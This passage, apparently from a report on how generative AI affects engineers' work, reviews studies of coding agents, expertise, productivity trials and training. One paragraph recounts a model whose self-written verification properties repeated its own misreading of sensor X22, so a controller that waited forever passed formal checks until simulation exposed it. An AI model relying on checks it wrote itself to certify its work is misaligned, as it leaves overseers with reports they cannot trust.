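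Prior knowledge of machine learning made no clear difference in the trial, which suggests that domain engineers can get value from a chatbot without first studying how it works. But machine learning was also the subject of the exam, so the trial cannot show whether long experience designing bridges helps someone use a chatbot on a bridge. Students who knew almost nothing at the start showed no obvious advantage from ChatGPT, which hints that people need some grounding in a subject to question a chatbot about it.

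The exam tested what students had learned, whereas an employer would care more about what they could produce with the tool. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it. The trial understates the benefit of ChatGPT if those 20 were the least keen, and overstates it if they were good students with busy weeks. Anand and Idan recommend that firms run training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, but their trial did not test such a session.

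### How much knowledge of the subject helps

Better evidence on domain expertise comes from records of real work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, regardless of job title. For example, an accountant who had never written Python would rate as an expert if they stated exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and caught the case it got wrong.

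A session was a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, so the gap is not explained just by experts choosing easier jobs. When sessions ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

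Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only a little better than intermediates, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough. Experienced domain engineers have more than that in their own field, but they are novices when they ask an agent for something outside it, as a mechanical engineer might with a customer database. A software background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

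However, Anthropic's ratings mix domain expertise with interaction skill. The model judged expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom, so a person could score well on all three through careful habits with AI tools. Users who ask for tests also generate more of the evidence that verified success requires. The looser measure, at least partial success, is less open to this problem and shows a smaller gap, with 77% for novices and 91–92% for the others. Anthropic's finding about expertise and Anand and Idan's about interaction skill are probably, to some extent, the same finding.

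*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes a user study in which novices with coding agents submitted code as accurate as the experts' code but understood it less well. A manager who looks only at finished work could therefore miss the value of expertise. Agents raised accuracy on the initial task, but when participants had to extend their code without the agent, those who had used one did worse than others whose initial code was equally accurate. Engineers spend years modifying and defending designs after the first version, so the weaker understanding would probably harm a firm more than the study could measure.

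### How experienced developers work with agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years' professional experience. The developers mostly reviewed the agents' code carefully instead of "vibing", which means trusting the code without careful review.

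Eleven of the 13 developers were building something new, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one had the agent polish a human-written plan. They then gave the agent a few steps at a time. The median was 1.8 steps per request, and two developers with plans of about 70 steps never ran more than six at once. In one request, a developer described a feature for scoring annotations, listed the steps and the code to change, and told the agent to do only the first step.

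The developers checked results differently depending on how well they knew the area. Nine developers working within their expertise reviewed every change. Three working outside their expertise let the agent write code that they did not necessarily read, and watched its decisions and the running program. They stepped in when something looked wrong, for example when the agent tried to install extra software. This is weaker verification, but it may be all that someone who cannot judge the code can do.

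In the survey, 28 developers said agents were suitable for following a well-defined plan, and two said they were not. For business logic and work that needs domain knowledge, two said agents were suitable and 15 said they were not. No respondent thought an agent could replace human decisions. Huang and colleagues recruited the respondents through AI projects on GitHub, so this caution came from people who like the tools.

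Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, found similar habits among ten senior engineers, who said they delegated small pieces and insisted on changes short enough to review. In unfamiliar code, some preferred questions that are hard to answer misleadingly, such as what path a request takes through the program. The researchers also gave ten junior engineers a web application with three hidden faults and an agent to help find them. Some juniors let the agent lead, and one said they trusted it more than themselves in unfamiliar code. Others refused to read its long changes. One stopped the agent when it "started spiraling" and found that the fix took three lines. The comparison is a little unfair, because the seniors described their habits while the juniors worked under time pressure.

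Neither study tested whether these habits produce better work. A skill profile from Google, *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (Kam, Miller and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation. The researchers built it with 21 developers who were already expert users of AI, eight of them from outside Google. To join, the outside experts had to report that AI had a "major" or "transformative" effect on their work. The researchers therefore learned what successful users do, but had no unsuccessful users to compare them with. The profile lists 75 tasks and groups the necessary skills into four domains. Using generative AI is only one of them, alongside core software engineering, neighbouring engineering fields and non-engineering skills.

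Findings are similar for requirements engineers, who define and document what a system must do. Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE*, surveyed them between November 2024 and March 2025. About 130 people started the survey and 57 finished it. Ninety percent of respondents said their profession's skills would have to change, and they named AI literacy, prompting and the critical checking of results. By AI literacy they meant knowing roughly how the tools work and where they fail, which is far less than a course in machine learning would cover. Respondents found the tools useful for drafting specifications and spotting inconsistencies, but riskier for weighing trade-offs or building agreement among stakeholders. The researchers belong to a professional group that aims to offer training in this area, so they had some interest in finding a need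 for it.

### From a written requirement to controller code

The fertiliser reactor from the Spec2Control tests shows what these skills involve in physical engineering. The customer's document allows acid to flow only while the level sensor, LT-104, reads between 20% and 90%. Koziolek and colleagues use several requests to the model to turn such prose into a diagram. The model selects the ready-made blocks and recognises the control strategy, here one that keeps two inflows in a fixed ratio. It then connects the blocks, sets the alarms on LT-104 to 20% and 90%, and adds the OR and NOT logic that lets either alarm stop the flow. Ordinary software then draws the diagram.

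An engineer who knows reactors should notice a gap in the requirement. A low-level alarm stops the inflow below 20%, so, read literally, the requirement would prevent an empty reactor from ever filling. Somebody has to specify a start-up procedure that suspends the rule, perhaps elsewhere in the document. Spec2Control does not yet handle start-up and shutdown sequences.

The programming software catches mechanical errors, such as a connection between incompatible data types, but not wrong numbers, because an alarm set at 80 would load and run just as well as one set at 90. The model set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. For the other five, it either made up a value or missed one that the document gave. The 98.6% score for connections leaves out the OR and NOT logic because engineers can wire it correctly in many ways. Nobody measured the error rate for this logic, which is very important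 for safety.

Koziolek and colleagues estimate that drawing a diagram by hand takes about 86 to 128 minutes and fixing one generated by the system takes five, a labour saving of 94–96%. This excludes checking that the diagram does what the customer meant, which they estimate takes a median of 43 minutes with or without the tool. With checking included, the work takes 48 minutes instead of 128 to 171. The saving is still large, at 63–72%, but checking takes up about nine-tenths of the remaining time.

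The reviewers compared the diagrams with reference versions but did not run them against a simulated plant. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests programs written in structured text, a language for industrial controllers, by running them against a simulated machine. A controller reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. The simulated machine responds to each set of outputs, and its new state determines the next sensor readings.

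The models received a full specification of each task. In one of the easiest tasks, a gripper has to pick up a part. The table lists some of the details in that specification, with an example of what could go wrong if an engineer left each one out.

| What the engineer specifies | In the gripper task | Possible result if missing |
|---|---|---|
| What each signal means | One sensor shows that the gripper is holding the part | The program treats the command to close as proof of a grip |
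| How long devices take | Closing takes 0.10 to 0.20 seconds | The program moves on too early |
| What counts as finished | The gripper holds the part, fully closed, until the test ends | The program reports success and then lets go |
| The deadline | 15.5 seconds | The program waits indefinitely |
| What must never happen | Any action before the start signal | The machine moves while someone is loading it |

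Writing task specifications is harder than it looks. After four practitioners reviewed the 100 specifications, the researchers had to revise 18.

Suppose a program closes the gripper, waits 0.15 seconds and then lifts. It compiles and issues its commands in the right order. It works with a fast gripper, but with a slower one that is still within the specified range, the lift goes up without the part. A plant simulation that tests both speeds reveals the fault. The fix is to wait for the holding sensor instead of a fixed time, which an experienced automation engineer would probably have asked for at the start.

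Errors like this were common. AutoPLC, one of the workflows Kim and colleagues tested, compiles its programs before submitting them. Of the 452 test cases run on programs that compiled, 179 (40%) ended in failure, a safety violation or both.

A more subtle error got past formal verification, in which software checks a program against stated properties. The program had to release a part onto a receiver, and sensor X22 turns on once the receiver has the part. The model treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for the signal before letting go. The signal could not come on until the machine let go, so the machine waited forever. The model had also written the properties for the check and made the same mistake in them, so the program passed. Kim and colleagues found the error because the simulated gripper never opened. A person who knew what X22 meant could have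 found it by reading a single line.

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, completed 84% of cases that involved one basic function, 84% of those that linked several functions within one job, and 25% of those in which independent jobs had to share equipment. The shared-equipment cases also involved many more signals, so sharing may not be the only cause of the lower score. Each model wrote three separate programs per task, all of which counted towards its score, but had no tools or feedback to help it revise them. An engineer who tested and revised the code would very likely do better. The simulation leaves out contact forces, and nobody has compared it with measurements from real machines, so an engineer would still need to test the code on the equipment.

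### Whether prompting skill will last

Better models may make interaction skill obsolete. On the same benchmark, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 2% of all cases and GPT-5.5 completed 63%. Both had identical instructions, so the improvement came entirely from the model, and newer models would probably score higher still. A developer in Huang and colleagues' survey said that a few months earlier people had to break tasks into small pieces, but the new models could handle larger ones. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. If the tools keep improving like this, a course on phrasing requests could be out of date before everyone has taken it.

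Companies can also build the prompting into a product. Spec2Control ran all 65 test cases without human intervention because its developers had written the prompts in advance. Engineers who use it don't need to know how to prompt a model.

The opposing view is that as models improve, engineers need less skill in wording prompts and more in specifying and verifying. GPT-5.5 did well on PLCWorld partly because the researchers and four practitioners had already done the specifying. Most customers' documents are less complete. When Koziolek and colleagues tried Spec2Control on commercial projects, each company library needed its own prompts, and they had to interview experienced control engineers to write them. Anthropic found that people still made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do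 the work.

But models could take over much of the specifying and verifying as well. An agent that could run the simulated plant would detect that the gripper never opened and would probably work out why. It could also ask what X22 meant. It cannot read a fact that nobody has recorded, like the position of the disc magazines on Kersting and Benndorf's sorting machine. How much models can take over therefore depends largely on how much of an engineer's knowledge firms put into files, simulations and sensor descriptions that an agent can reach. Software firms are well ahead because their code and tests are already in one place. In factories and on building sites, much more of the knowledge is held only by people who have been there.

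On present evidence, skill in wording prompts will probably lose its value before the ability to specify tasks and check results does, particularly in physical engineering. Anthropic suggests that if expert users' advantage starts to shrink, this prediction may be wrong, because models would be beginning to supply the judgement that people now bring. Its seven months of data are not enough to settle the question, although the gap between software workers and everyone else stayed the same throughout.

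Many senior engineers may already have more of the lasting skill than they realise, because they have spent years writing briefs for contractors and checking their work. In Anthropic's data, managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation, slightly above software engineers. Practice at delegating may explain this, but managers may also be more likely to tell the agent when it has done what they wanted.

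## What happens to the output of experienced engineers

Researchers have measured the effect of generative tools on finished work mainly among software developers, and they don't agree on what to measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a single study typically uses five. A 26% gain in one study and a 19% loss in another don't necessarily conflict, because the tool, the people and the measure may all differ. Experienced developers gained a little from code completion in 2022, lost productivity in a careful trial of early-2025 assistants, and gained from agents in 2026, though the size of the latest gains is still uncertain.

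### Code completion at three companies

Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the largest early trials of GitHub Copilot, when it only suggested code as the developer typed. Microsoft gave Copilot to a random group of developers and withheld it from another group for seven months, and Accenture did the same for four. The manufacturer gave it to everyone over two months, with some teams starting up to six weeks before others.

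*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) pooled trials at three companies, covering 4,867 developers, and found that those using Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The individual trials were noisy, and even the pooled estimate has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 6% and 46%. Walsh's *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* reports that only about 60% of developers at these companies had adopted Copilot after a year. If the 26% applies to users, the gain across everyone with a licence was closer to 16%.

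Recent hires and junior developers completed 27–39% more tasks, while senior developers completed 8–13% more. Demirer told Walsh that the researchers saw little effect among experienced developers. The researchers had no access to the code, so they could not tell whether its quality changed.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, tested more capable assistants on people who had less to learn from them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers planned tasks on their existing projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). They thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

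A likely reason for the slowdown is that these developers already knew their code well. A developer who knows which line to change can change it quickly, whereas using an assistant means writing a request and reading the answer. Checking the output of earlier assistants also took a lot of time. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which developers spent over half their time evaluating and editing the tool's output, and another in which developers later deleted 18% of the suggested code they had accepted.

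The trial included only 16 people, and they used tools that few developers would choose now. But it tested skilled people doing familiar work, the group whose output firms most want to raise, more directly than any other trial from that period.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on 143 code repositories.

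| Trial and group | Developers | Time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero. METR still thinks the developers were faster with AI, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster, because many people avoided working without AI.

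To see how this lowers the estimate, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, for an average saving of 23%. Each task she submits has an even chance of being assigned to the group where AI is barred, so she withholds two of the four she would least like to do by hand. The trial then measures an average saving of 16% on the eight she submits. Randomisation doesn't correct this because it happens after she has chosen. It makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but gives METR no information about the ones she withheld.

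If a colleague saves 50% on every task and declines to take part for that reason, the average saving for the two developers is about 37%, but the trial still measures 16%. Results can also be skewed after tasks are assigned. If a developer abandons the slowest tasks assigned to be done without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

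In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more developers unwilling to work without AI.

METR's argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. The early-2025 trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its developers badly misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed. Developers may also withhold tasks because doing them by hand is tedious, even if it isn't much slower. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is partly a complaint about effort.

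*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), tests whether developers can predict which tasks AI will speed up. Before METR assigned each task, the developer had estimated how long it would take with and without AI. TFD found a speed-up of 12% on tasks where the developer expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This suggests that developers' expectations are somewhat informative, though much less than their confidence implies. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference. Task length may also explain some of the gap, since AI can save an hour only on fairly long tasks.

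TFD estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. The estimate rises to about 20% if half the tasks and developers were missing and their gains were near the top of the observed range. TFD chose these assumptions to be generous to AI and does not offer 20% as a best guess. The refusals could hide a gain several times the measured one, but a threefold speed-up would require the missing tasks to be very different from those in the trial.

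METR's *Progress Report* (2026) now describes this design as unreliable, although it also says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size.

### Felt speed and measured speed

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, and the median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the same people gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Even the most favourable end of METR's late-2025 interval, 38% less time, amounts to working 1.6 times as fast.

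AI can increase engineers' speed more than the value of their work because it changes which tasks they take on. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but who would never have built it by hand because it isn't very important to the project. Similarly, a civil engineer who now produces six versions of a drainage layout instead of two could report a threefold gain, even if the client needed only one.

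METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who said on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could see public output from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample probably also leans towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

Developers also seem to overlook changes in how they work. Sergeyuk and colleagues, most of whom work for the software company JetBrains, analysed two years of logs from 400 developers who used AI in their code editor and 400 who did not. The AI users wrote much more code, but they also deleted more and switched between tasks more often. In a survey of 62 other developers, respondents said AI had made them more productive and had changed little else. The logs and the survey covered different people, so they do not directly prove that developers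 misjudge these changes, but deleting code and switching tasks are easy to forget when estimating time saved.

Asking engineers whether a tool saves them time is therefore a poor way for a firm to find out. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead, but that would help only if they had seen some actual output.

### Command-line agents at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured output at Microsoft by counting merged pull requests rather than relying on self-reports. They tracked engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the week of 5 January 2026 and compared their output until 29 April with an estimate of what they would have produced without the tools.

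The estimate came from a synthetic control, a weighted mix of non-users that follows the adopters' past output as closely as possible. The researchers sampled engineers who never used either tool, divided them randomly into ten groups and calculated each group's daily merged pull requests. They fitted a statistical model of how the adopters' output moved with that of the ten groups over the 461 days before the rollout, then used it to predict the adopters' output for the 115 days after. Anything that affected both adopters and non-users, such as a holiday or a company-wide deadline, also affects the prediction, so it cancels out when the prediction is compared with actual output.

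The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero. This makes it unlikely that the method finds gains where none exist. But an engineer may have started using an agent in January because a coding-heavy project was beginning, which the October check can't detect. The analysis also covers only people who used the tools in that first week, and they were probably keener than the average engineer.

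The second part of the study compares each engineer's weeks with that engineer's other weeks:

$$\ln E[\text{merged}_{iw}]=\alpha_i+\tau_w+\beta_{d}$$

Here $\text{merged}_{iw}$ is the number of pull requests that engineer $i$ merged from week $w$, $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting traits of the engineer, such as skill or role, and $\tau_w$ accounts for events that affected everyone that week. The term $\beta_d$ is the effect of using an agent on $d$ days, compared with weeks of no use. For three days of use, the researchers found a $\beta_d$ of 0.14, or about 15% more merged pull requests. For five or more days, the increase was 50%.

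The steep rise probably overstates the effect of using the tools more often. An engineer who takes Thursday and Friday off will have fewer days of tool use that week and also fewer merged pull requests. The term $\tau_w$ removes the effect of company holidays but not of personal days off. The researchers add that engineers may use agents more in weeks when their tasks are easier, and they treat the pattern as an association only. The 24% from the synthetic control is a safer estimate of the effect.

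Mid-level engineers who used AI three days a week merged 21% more pull requests. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more. Gains were also larger for people who had been at Microsoft for a short time or a very long time than for those with 5 to 15 years there. The researchers distrust the very large gain among people in their first year, even though they excluded anyone with under six months, because new employees merge more as they settle in anyway. Senior managers usually write little code, so a few extra pull requests could be a large percentage gain for them.

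A count of merged pull requests treats a corrected typo and a redesigned payment system as equal, and it rises if people split the same work into smaller pieces. It also leaves out reviewers' time and the extra work later caused by code that works but is hard to maintain. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that the open question is whether the extra output makes better software.

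The study found a 25% gain in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and an 11% gain in weeks when they used Claude Code. Microsoft employs the researchers and sells Copilot CLI, which competes with Claude Code. The result surprised the researchers because developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. They suggest that engineers used the two tools for different tasks or that Copilot CLI suited Microsoft's systems better. Either could be true, but a firm choosing between the tools shouldn't rely on this comparison.

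### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to software releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because a developer who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately.

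The table gives their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and a release is a numbered version of the software that people can use. The interactive agents, such as Claude Code, worked alongside the developer.

| Weekly output per developer | Code completion | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
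| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Including agents that work unattended brings the cumulative gain to 180% for commits and 30% for releases. Some of the gain may reflect developers adopting tools just as they become busier. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found 23% more commits. That is far less than the 109% for interactive agents, but not much less than the 36% for code completion.

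Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding when to release it. If the previous stage produces $A$ times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage changes by

$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}}=\left[\theta A^{-3}+(1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

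$\theta$ measures how heavily the stage depends on what it receives from the previous one. The −3 comes from the researchers' estimate that the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In a hypothetical stage where $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling the incoming code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Across several such stages, a huge increase in code can produce only a small increase in releases.

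The formula assumes that people don't shift their time towards the stages that slow the work down. In practice they would, so it best describes the first months after adoption. Data from company software are still consistent with it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that coding output rose across 718 firms but that slower code review held back part of the gain from agents.

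Even the number of releases may overstate how much the tools help. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four online marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

In the three company trials, junior developers gained the most, while in Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users who knew their subject had the highest success rates. The advantage may have moved from novices to experts, and improvements in the tools give some reason to expect this.

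Code completion mostly fills in details that a senior developer already knows, and its suggestions are short enough for a junior to check by running the code. An agent handles those details itself, so the person's job is to choose the task and judge a large result. Anthropic found that one instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'.

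Experienced engineers gain less from an AI assistant, however, when they already know the code. The developers in METR's first trial were experts on their own projects, so the assistant could add little to what they knew. They might have gained a lot on an unfamiliar project, where an assistant can explain what each part does. Trials that classify engineers only by years of experience don't separate these two situations.

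Anthropic's figures also can't show whether experts or novices gain more from Claude, because both groups used it and the figures don't include how they would have done without it. An expert who succeeds 33% of the time with Claude might have succeeded fairly often alone, while a novice who succeeds 15% of the time might never have succeeded alone. In that case, the novice could gain as much as the expert despite succeeding less often.

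Demirer and colleagues measured changes in output, and their data are evidence against a simple shift towards experts. They ranked developers by their activity before adopting a tool and found the largest percentage gains among the least active, for code completion and for both types of agent. With interactive agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more.

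Those percentages start from very different levels, though. The least active quarter had averaged about 0.4 commits a week and gained less than one, while the most active had averaged about 21 and gained around 13. An employer who wants more finished work would care more about the second gain. Activity is also not the same as experience, since a veteran engineer who contributes to public projects only on the occasional weekend would be among the least active.

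Murphy-Hill and colleagues found larger gains at both ends of the seniority range, which doesn't support a shift in one direction either. The evidence suggests that experienced developers got little from code completion and lost time with some early-2025 assistants, but now gain substantially from agents. Less experienced developers gained earlier and still do. Experts still seem more likely to get a correct result, which counts of commits or pull requests don't measure.

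### Whether gains grow with months of use

If people get better at using AI through practice, a firm could expect its gains to grow for some time after it buys a tool. In its March 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared a week of Claude conversations from February 2026 by people who had signed up at least six months earlier with those by newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, and 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the country.

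Longer-term users delegated whole tasks less often and went back and forth with Claude more, which looks like a learned habit. But people who signed up early may have been better suited to the tool from the start. People who tried Claude a year earlier, got poor results and left are also missing from the data, which makes the remaining users look more successful. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. The effect of practice on success is therefore probably smaller than 3 to 5 points, at least for users in general. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the data cover all kinds of users, not only engineers.

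Demirer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models by following developers who had adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. Among early Claude Code users, the gain in commits declined and then levelled off while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of code completion, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, showed no growth after the initial burst. The researchers conclude that the growing gains from agents come mainly from better models. Code completion takes little skill to use, though, so its lack of growth is weaker evidence about whether practice helps with agents.

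A newer model can also help more than months of practice seem to. In METR's pilot on speeding up a script, participants with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6.

The gains seem to last. Demirer and colleagues found that they persisted for at least 30 weeks. At Microsoft, the estimated gain was 29% in February 2026 and 20% in March and April, a drop that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Cursor, an AI code editor, in which the gain to open-source projects faded in the second month and disappeared by the third. They suggest that the newer agents are better, and they point out that the Cursor study averaged over whole projects, where less enthusiastic users join over time and lower the average.

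To measure learning, a firm would have to follow the same engineers using the same model for several months, which is hard when vendors replace models so often.

### How far this applies to physical engineering

The software results come from the field where generative tools are most advanced, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply to other fields. The closest counterpart in physical engineering is the 63–72% labour saving that Koziolek and colleagues estimated for Spec2Control. They estimated it step by step and did not compare engineers who had the tool with engineers who didn't. The research on SAP2000 did not time engineers at work.

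Gains are likely to be smaller in physical engineering for now. A software developer can run tests in minutes and withdraw a faulty change the same afternoon. A structural engineer can run an analysis almost as quickly, but it will not show that the brief left out a snow load, and a foundation is hard to change after the concrete has set. Physical projects also have more stages that AI does not speed up, such as site surveys, permits, fabrication and commissioning. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each of these stages absorbs part of any gain in the design office.

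Engineers who design physical products with a general chat assistant may resemble the developers in METR's first trial, because they know their work well and the assistant has only the information they paste in. If so, experienced engineers could take longer on familiar designs while feeling faster. Tools that read the project file, such as those from Autodesk and Siemens, should reduce this problem, just as agents with access to the whole codebase have probably helped developers.

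Physical engineering resembles software work in its repetitive middle stages, such as entering a frame's geometry or writing routine control code. The software figures are a reasonable guide to the size of the gain on those tasks, but they are much less useful for estimating how much sooner a project such as a bridge will be finished.

An engineering firm could get better evidence from its own staff by copying METR's original design and randomly choosing which tasks engineers may use AI for. This design stopped working in software because too many developers refused to do half their tasks without AI. It would probably still work with engineers who work on physical systems, because fewer of them depend on the tools so far.

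## How organisations train engineers and what trials of training found

Many software engineers seem to have received generative tools with little or no training. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025, and four in five used the tools regularly. Many of their employers paid for access, but fewer offered training, clear policies or goals for using the tools. The fifth who did not use them mainly cited a lack of skill or time, no obvious need, or tools that weren't good enough yet. Training helps engineers who lack skill, but those who lack time also need their employers to free some up.

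Employers also disagree about what training generative tools require, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study of more than twenty large companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Some tools lowered the skill a task needed, while others required as much domain expertise as before, or more.

Some engineers learn without any training programme. Armstrong and Shah describe Mark, an engineering director who began by asking ChatGPT playful questions soon after its release. He then used it for emails, software tests and the front end of an app, which was outside his specialty. He watched videos about prompting in his own time and then taught his team. This costs the employer nothing, but it depends on having someone like Mark in the team.

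### What trainees do and what can go wrong

Short prompting courses aim to change how people word their requests. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) describes a 45-minute lesson in which engineering students learned to structure a prompt, ask for common changes to a dataset and repair a prompt that gave a wrong result. They then practised on three prompt-writing exercises. The lesson does not teach the engineering knowledge that a good request depends on.

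Wording prompts is also only part of the job. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 95 software engineers twice, six months apart. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. A lesson on prompts covers some of the directing but very little of the evaluating and correcting.

Hands-on training uses the engineer's own work. An automation engineer might bring the control narrative for a current project, draft a diagram from it with the AI tool and compare the result with a diagram drawn by hand. The session loses most of its value if data rules prevent the engineer from entering the real narrative into the tool. The engineer may also give up on the tool if the first task is one it does badly.

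Hackathons, in which staff spend a day or so building something with the tools, can have little connection to daily work. To gain experience, a staffing company in Armstrong and Shah's study built a tool that writes job descriptions, although it expected to be able to buy one more cheaply before long. Such a project is a reasonable way to train a few technical staff, but it wouldn't teach most engineers much about their own tasks. Companies in the study became less willing to spend technical staff's time on these projects as more ready-made products came on sale.

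Software can also do the coaching. *Prompt Coach* (2026) describes a tutor that questions developers about their prompts instead of rewriting them. After trying it, 15 professional developers rated whether their prompts and confidence had improved. Those ratings are weak evidence, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged even their own speed.

Protocols and templates change how engineers work, so they should help even those who remember nothing from a course. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers' security habits, recommends shared prompt templates and review checklists. Some developers had their own precautions, such as restricting an agent's permissions or asking it repeatedly about security, but had not shared them with colleagues. Teams can also store standing instructions for an agent alongside their code. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links such files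 to less harm to code quality after teams adopt agents. The files may not be the cause, because a team that writes down instructions for its agent is probably careful in other ways.

A template also spreads any mistakes it contains. If a firm's template for frame models has no line for snow load, everyone who uses it will be more likely to leave the load out, including people who would have remembered it on their own.

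Peer champions are colleagues who help others with the tool. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) suggests having one or two per team, each with 10% of their working time set aside for this, and a team wiki with examples from the team's own code. Social influence seems to matter, since Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers at Microsoft were more likely to try a new agent when their peers and managers used it.

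But enthusiasts can be poor guides to what other people need. One real estate company in Armstrong and Shah's study tried its AI tools first with its best brokers, and the pilot failed. These brokers already had experience and long contact lists, so they needed different things from the tools than newer brokers did. In an engineering firm, a champion who writes scripts for fun may not notice what stops a colleague who has never opened a command line.

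Finally, an employer can give engineers a secure tool, rules about data and some protected time to experiment, such as the "AI Fridays" that *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* lists. This gives them permission to practise, which matters when many already use unapproved tools, but it doesn't show them what good use looks like. If the rules exclude client drawings, engineers can practise only on invented problems, which tend to have all the necessary facts in one place.

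### What companies report about their programmes

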